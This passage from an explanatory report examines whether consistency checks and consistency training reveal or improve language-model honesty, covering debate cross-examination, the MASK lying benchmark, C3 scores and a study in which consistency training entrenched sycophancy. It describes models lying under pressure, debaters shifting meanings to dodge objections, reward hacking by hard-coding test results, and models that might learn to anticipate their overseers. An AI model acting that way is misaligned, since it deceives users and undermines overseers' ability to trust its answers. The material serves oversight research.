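This method relies on both within-context and across-context coherence. When the model predicts a label, the prompt contains the other labels, most of which the model generated earlier, so each prediction is conditioned largely on the model's own output. But the model predicts each label in a separate query that contains a different set of labels, and the logical rules compare labels from different queries. One guess can't determine the rest of the labels the way it can in a single conversation, because the algorithm can later remove that label and test it against the others.

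A label with a low probability doesn't fit the pattern in the other labels, but either the label or the pattern may be wrong. The method can therefore settle on a wrong concept if the labels fit it as well as they fit the right one. On three tasks, training a model on the method's labels worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from paid workers. The method failed when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's training made that the natural way to sort poems.

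### Cross-examination in debate

In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The idea is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still be able to recognise the better argument. But a dishonest debater can use a vague term early and decide what it means only after seeing the opponent's objection, so every statement in the transcript the judge reads fits the ones before it.

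Barnes and Christiano described cross-examination in 2020 as a remedy for debaters who avoid objections by changing what their claims mean. The opponent may question a separate copy of the debater, restored to an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the objection, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids it. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent shows the judge the conflict.

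An uninterrupted transcript is a weaker test because the debater can read its earlier statements and keep new ones consistent with them. Suppose the debater gives one answer to a side question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, as the model did for the museum's opening year. A copy that hasn't seen the debater's first answer will contradict it 42% of the time. With five such independent questions, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%.

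The copy sees the debate up to the point where the opponent restored it, so its context isn't entirely fresh. If the debater had already committed to a claim by then, the copy will tend to repeat it. Copies also share the same weights, so a debater that always arrives at the same false claim will pass. And a contradiction on a side question shows only that the debater is unreliable on that question, and it may still be right about the main one.

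Cross-examination can look for contradictions that no fixed rule describes. Fluri and colleagues mention work that used several rounds of questions to find these "soft" inconsistencies, though in settings where the correct answers were available.

### Statements made under pressure

In lying benchmarks, the experimenter deliberately tries to make a model's answers differ between contexts. In the MASK benchmark (2025), Ren and colleagues gave a model a prompt that pressures it to assert something false, for example by casting it as a company's spokesperson. In separate queries, they used neutral prompts to ask the model for its view of the same fact. If the neutral answers agree and the statement made under pressure contradicts them, MASK counts that statement as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, MASK assigns the model no belief on that point.

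The benchmark scores accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief with the correct answer. A model that believes something false and states that belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest. This distinction matters for oversight because checking only against correct answers would treat an honest mistake and a lie the same way.

The experimenter needs to ask the neutral questions in fresh contexts, because a model asked for its belief straight after making the false statement might defend the statement, as GPT-4 did with its invented factorisations.

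MASK therefore needs the neutral answers to be stable across contexts, and an unstable model can look dishonest. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the opposite answer 30% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure. Three neutral answers will agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). When they do, the statement made under pressure will contradict them in about a third of cases, and the benchmark will count this random variation as a lie. An experimenter can estimate this effect by adding a neutral query and counting how often its answer contradicts the others.

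A consistency check misses a model that gives the same false answer in the neutral prompts. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a set of test cases in which models say things they believe to be false. The techniques that worked best were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception, neither of which relies on finding a contradiction.

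### Could enough checks favour honesty?

An overseer could also train for coherence, adding conditions until only honest answers can meet them all. In the 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Paul Christiano proposed an experiment on this idea. A model has learned to predict both English and French text, and its trainers want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and word meanings, but not about tone. They train it to be accurate where they can check. On tone, they train it only to be plausible and coherent, for example by comparing the tone it reports with the sentence's literal meaning, or by asking about the same French construction in several passages.

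According to the post, these conditions push the model towards either "telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". The model already has to tell the truth about grammar and word meanings, so telling the truth about tone too may be the easiest thing for it to learn. In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that each added condition rules out more bad ways of answering. He thought honesty would become much more plausible if the answers looked coherent however a person investigated them.

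Jonathan Uesato objected that a "coherent-but-often-inaccurate" model satisfies the training conditions as well as a completely honest one, as does a model at any level of inaccuracy in between. He expected training for plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which would make the remaining errors harder to find. Christiano replied that staying coherent takes a lot of work and requires the model to understand what the words mean to people.

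They came closer to agreeing on a special case. If the simpler answers are known to be right and fully determine the harder one, an answer that passes the coherence check must be right too. Uesato accepted this but thought it rarely applies. Usually the simpler answers leave several possibilities open. A sentence's literal meaning, for instance, may fit both an angry tone and a sad one.

The forecasting studies give some support to each side. Adding events to the set that Andrews and Sarkar test can't lower the measured incoherence, and questions that linked several stocks or days exposed more of it. More conditions therefore rule out more sets of answers. But Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, so no number of logical checks would rule it out. Whether training would produce an honest model or a coherent,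 inaccurate one depends on which is easier to learn, and these studies didn't test that.

Christiano's argument is stronger if the questions come in fresh contexts, where a model has to produce the same invented story from its weights each time. That is hard unless training has made the story stable.

### Methods, contexts and blind spots

| Method | Contexts used | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules (Fluri and colleagues) | A separate query for each question | Wrong answers that obey the rules; contradictions within a conversation |
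| Arbitrage (Paleka and colleagues; Andrews and Sarkar) | A separate query for each forecast | Coherent but inaccurate forecasts; relations the tester left out |
| SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy | Several samples from the same prompt | Contradictions between different questions; errors repeated in every sample |
| Contrast-consistent search | A separate run for a statement and its negation, with the probe reading internal numbers | Any other property that is true of exactly one text in each pair |
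| Internal coherence maximization | Separate queries, each showing the model the other labels | A wrong concept that fits the labels equally well |
| Cross-examination in debate | Copies of the debater that can't see what came later | False claims that every copy repeats; commitments made before the copy's starting point |
| MASK | Separate queries for the pressured statement and the neutral answers | Lies that the model also tells in neutral prompts; random variation that looks like lying |
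| Reading one transcript | A single context | Any contradiction that appears only in a fresh context |

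## Does agreement across contexts show that an answer is true?

Agreement across contexts is evidence that an answer is true, because a model's guesses tend to vary. But it can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every context, and training a model to give consistent answers can make such errors more common.

### Adding an irrelevant sentence to the question

*Is This Your Final Answer?* tests whether a model's answers change when harmless text appears before the question. The researchers call their score cross-contextual consistency, or C3, and compute it in four steps:

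1. GPT-4.1 writes short sentences on the same topic as the question that don't help or hinder the answer. For "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?", one such sentence is "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."
2. The model being tested answers the original question 30 times at temperature 1.
3. It answers 30 more times with one of the added sentences in front of the question.
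4. The researchers measure how far the second set of answers differs from the first. A small difference gives a high score.

For questions with short answers, the score is

C3 = 1 − ½ × (sum over all answers a of (pₐ − qₐ)²)

where pₐ is the share of replies giving answer a without the added sentence and qₐ is the share with it. Suppose the model in the museum example says 1962 70% of the time and 1964 30% of the time, and the added sentence changes this to 45% and 55%. Both shares move by 0.25, so the score is 1 − ½ × (0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 0.94, even though the most common answer has changed. The score falls to 0 only if the model switches completely from one settled answer to another.

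The formula therefore can't detect guessing when the model guesses the same way in both contexts. A model that picks evenly among four options, both with and without the added sentence, scores 1, the same as a model that is always right. The researchers also tried a simpler score, how often an answer from one set matches an answer from the other, which would give the guessing model 0.25. The two scores worked about equally well on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

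The published SimpleQA results don't fit the formula well. The models got most of the questions wrong, and the average gap between C3 and accuracy was only 0.166, so most of their C3 scores must have been low. Under the formula, low scores would mean that an irrelevant sentence usually made the models switch from one settled answer to another, which is unlikely. The researchers may have computed the scores differently.

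### How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones

The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. The comparison method is repeated sampling, which measures how often a model's answers to the unchanged question agree. The table averages the results over 16 models.

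| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | C3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.056 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.031 |
| MMLU High School Statistics (multiple choice) | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.020 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.079 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.015 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.035 |

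C3 did better than repeated sampling on all six benchmarks, by an average of about 0.04. Repeated sampling alone achieved 87% of C3's advantage over chance on SVAMP and 90% on SimpleQA. Both methods did far better than asking the model how confident it was, which gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54.

Results also varied by model. On SimpleQA, repeated sampling beat C3 for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced the tailored sentences with random text from the web, C3's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.801, only slightly above the 0.792 from repeated sampling. Most of C3's small gain on SimpleQA therefore seems to depend on choosing sentences that suit the topic.

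The paper also compares C3 with answers to paraphrased questions, but those figures look unreliable. In the detailed SVAMP results, paraphrasing has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than repeated sampling for all 16 models, and its gap between score and accuracy is exactly 0.015 larger. Sixteen separate measurements would not differ by the same amount, so the paper gives no sound basis for ranking C3 above paraphrasing. The pattern is also a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the paper's other figures.

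C3 rose with release month across 26 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, and the researchers conclude that models are becoming more credible. But they tested this trend only on MMLU High School Statistics, where C3 hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The higher scores there show that newer models are more stable, which is weak evidence that their answers are more often true.

Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally matched correctness more closely in larger models. Agreement may therefore be a more useful sign of truth in a capable model than in a weak one. A weak model can give a stable answer for reasons unrelated to the question, such as always choosing the same option.

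### Related facts and misleading text

The sentences in the C3 study are harmless, so the study doesn't test whether a model would keep a right answer when the context contains arguments against it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

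When asked who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, one model always named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Palis. Repeated sampling of the original prompt would have given Viana a perfect consistency score.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a model holds on to a fact more firmly if it also knows the facts around it. They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with about eight related questions, and defined a neighbourhood score:

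score = (share of correct answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares of correct answers to the related questions)

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or 0.69. One low accuracy reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average, and a related question that the model never gets right lowers the score to 0.

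They then took the questions that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% that had the highest neighbourhood scores with the 35% that had the lowest. The prompt contained one message from another agent, and this message either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high neighbourhood score | Fall in accuracy, low neighbourhood score |
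|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on the low-scoring questions and from 90% to 80% on the high-scoring ones as more agents gave it the wrong answer. These figures leave out refusals. The reasoning model declined to answer low-scoring questions more often, and its drop of 22.6 points covers only the questions it still attempted.

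Computing the neighbourhood score requires the right answers to the related questions, so it is not a consistency check as this report uses the term. The score also can't show that a stable answer is true, since Xu and colleagues began with answers they knew to be right. A model whose related beliefs all fit a false answer might resist correction just as firmly. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on questions that a model always gets wrong and see whether accurate advice changes its answers.

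### Errors that appear in every context

Suppose the museum opened in 1962, but the model learned from a mistaken web page that it opened in 1964. The model's answers will agree in every context, because they all come from the same mistake.

Asking in more contexts stops helping after a certain point. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. It knows 70 answers, has a fixed wrong belief about 10, and guesses evenly on the other 20.

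| Answers the overseer accepts | Number accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer to each question | 100 | 80% |
| Only those that agree in two contexts | 90 | 83% |
| Only those that agree in five contexts | 81 | 87% |
| Only those that agree in every one of many contexts | 80 | 87.5% |

Agreement filters out the guesses, so accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. Adding more contexts can't raise it further, because the 10 fixed errors appear in every context. An overseer can't calculate this limit without knowing how many of the model's errors are fixed, and agreement alone doesn't show this.

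Errors of this kind appear in the C3 study. The researchers labelled questions "biased" if the models' average accuracy was low and their average C3 was high. MMLU High School Statistics had a notable cluster of these questions. The researchers suggest that they trigger misconceptions that several models share. The format may also contribute, because the prompt asked for a single letter, and a model that can't do the calculation without writing out the steps may choose the same letter every time. In either case, comparing different models wouldn't reveal the error if they all made the same mistake.

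The model that agrees with itself more often can be the less reliable of two. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured self-agreement on 491 concepts and found that models with higher scores reproduced more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. They call this a "consistency dilemma" because software that relies on a model to check its own work needs the model to apply concepts the same way each time. The result comes from only ten models, but it is a reason not to choose a model for medical work by its self-agreement alone.

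### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use consistency as a training signal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise two answers that look fine on their own and contradict each other. They propose to maximise the average value of

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are related inputs and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them. The function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. The model produces each answer from its own input, so the objective rewards across-context coherence.

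The researcher chooses which relation to enforce. To reduce sycophancy, x₁ and x₂ would contain the same question but different user opinions, and φ would be −1 whenever the answers differed. For facts, Pres and colleagues propose that if two statements contradict each other, the model should call one true and the other false. That rule needs refining, because two contradictory statements can both be false. "Lisbon is in Spain" and "Lisbon is in France" contradict each other, but the rule would penalize a model that correctly rejected both.

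The objective doesn't depend on which answer is true, as the museum example shows. If the model answers 1962 with probability p in each of two contexts, its answers clash at a rate of 2p(1 − p), so the average value of φ is −2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is −0.42, and it rises as p moves from 0.7 towards 1. Training therefore raises the probability of the answer that was already more likely. If 1962 is right, accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, but if 1964 is right, it falls from 30% to 0%. The consistency rate reaches 100% in both cases.

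A model could also score perfectly by refusing every question or giving answers too vague to contradict each other. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues combine φ with an ordinary training objective, such as imitating correct answers:

ordinary objective + λ × (average value of φ)

A larger λ gives consistency more weight. A stricter version allows only models with no contradictions, and another version moves the model towards the nearest set of answers that satisfies the rule.

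### When consistency training makes behaviour worse

Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a training method to stop irrelevant cues from changing a model's answers. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It then learns to give the same answer when the prompt includes a cue, such as a user's claim that the answer is 14. Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model's internal activations to match on the two prompts. If the model answers the clean prompt correctly, both methods should make it less sycophantic.

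Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested both methods and five others at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained copies of seven open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied consistency training and compared how often each copy misbehaved before and after.

| Behaviour | What the models had learned to do | Effect of consistency training |
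|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Get a high score without doing the task, for example by hard-coding the expected test results | Usually reduced it, in 80% of runs for two of the methods |
| Emergent misalignment | Behave badly in general after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice | Usually reduced it, in 74–76% of runs for two of the methods |
| Spurious correlations | Rate restaurant reviews by a coincidental cue, such as a mention of "ambiance" | Little overall effect |
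| Sycophancy | Confirm a user's wrong answer to a maths problem | Usually increased it, with a reduction in only 12–42% of runs depending on the method |

All seven methods, including the two designed to remove the influence of cues, increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. The percentages count only the direction of the change, so a method that often increased sycophancy slightly and occasionally reduced it a lot would still look harmful. Africa and Mani had also made the models sycophantic on purpose, with examples in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, so ordinary models may respond differently.

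Africa and Mani propose that consistency training removes behaviour that changes easily with the context and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The museum calculation gives the same result, since the objective moves a model towards its most common answer. If a sycophantic model agrees with the user under almost every wording, consistency training therefore makes it more sycophantic.

They also prove a condition for methods that draw several answers, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method picks the best of three:

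- if sycophantic answers always score higher, the method picks one unless all three are honest: 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6% of the time
- if honest answers always score higher, it picks a sycophantic one only when all three are sycophantic: 0.6³, or 21.6% of the time
- if the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 60%

A developer can therefore estimate the risk beforehand by checking whether the score favours bad answers. In the experiments, however, this explained little, because most of the changes occurred where the score was roughly unrelated to the misbehaviour. Africa and Mani attribute much of the reduction in the fragile behaviours to training on the model's own output, even when the answers had not been selected. The selection and refinement steps did contribute to the growth in sycophancy.

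The seven methods also enforce different kinds of coherence. One tests coherence across contexts: it queries the model separately for the answer in three formats and keeps the answer only if the standard version agrees with at least one of the others. Another has the model revise its own draft, so self-conditioning can carry a mistake from the draft into the training data. Results for "consistency training" as a whole are therefore only a rough guide to what training for across-context coherence would do.

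### What a passed check is worth after training

A consistency check gives evidence about truth because wrong answers fail it more often than right ones. Training a model to pass the check can remove that difference.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right and that right answers always agree across contexts. Before training, wrong answers agree 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an answer that passes the check is right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 95%. After training, 80% of answers are still right, but wrong ones now agree 90% of the time. An answer that passes is then right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 82%. The consistency rate has risen from 84% to 98%, but the overseer now learns almost nothing from seeing an answer pass. Uesato feared this outcome in the exchange with Christiano, where training for plausibility makes the remaining errors harder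 to find.

Pres and colleagues recommend training for correctness alongside consistency. On questions with known answers, a correctness loss turns some wrong answers into right ones, so training does more than make the model's errors more uniform. The loss can also help with an unknown answer when known answers fully determine it, the special case that Uesato accepted. Otherwise, the benefit depends on whether the habit of answering correctly carries over to questions that nobody can check. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency will generalise to new relations, as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others, but they don't test this.

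Results from Xu and colleagues give limited support to training of this kind. They trained models to retain facts under changing contexts, which made the facts about 30% less brittle than comparison methods did. But the trainers could verify these facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a model's false beliefs.

Another reply is to keep some checks out of training. A developer could train a model on paraphrases and negations, then test its forecasts with Bayes' rule. If the model only learned to satisfy the rules it was trained on, its wrong answers should still fail the others. Forecasting experiments suggest that held-out checks can detect this. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasts repaired to satisfy some checks were not reliably more consistent on others, and that a prompt that made GPT-4's forecasts for opposite events add up to 100% didn't improve its consistency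 on paraphrases or Bayes' rule.

Held-out checks become less useful if consistency generalises as well as Pres and colleagues hope, because a model could then give answers that fit the same falsehood even under rules it was not trained on. They acknowledge a version of this risk, in which a model is coherent because it consistently follows an unsafe policy and may learn to anticipate its overseers. They answer that a wide enough range of constraints makes deception harder to maintain and easier to notice, which is close to Christiano's argument for adding conditions. Neither argument helps with an honest mistake, which a model can repeat under every check.

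The developer must also avoid using the held-out results to choose between versions of a model. If a team trains ten versions and keeps the one that does best on the held-out checks, it has selected for passing those checks, even though no version was trained on them. So to measure how often the model's consistent answers are wrong, an overseer needs some questions with independently verified answers.
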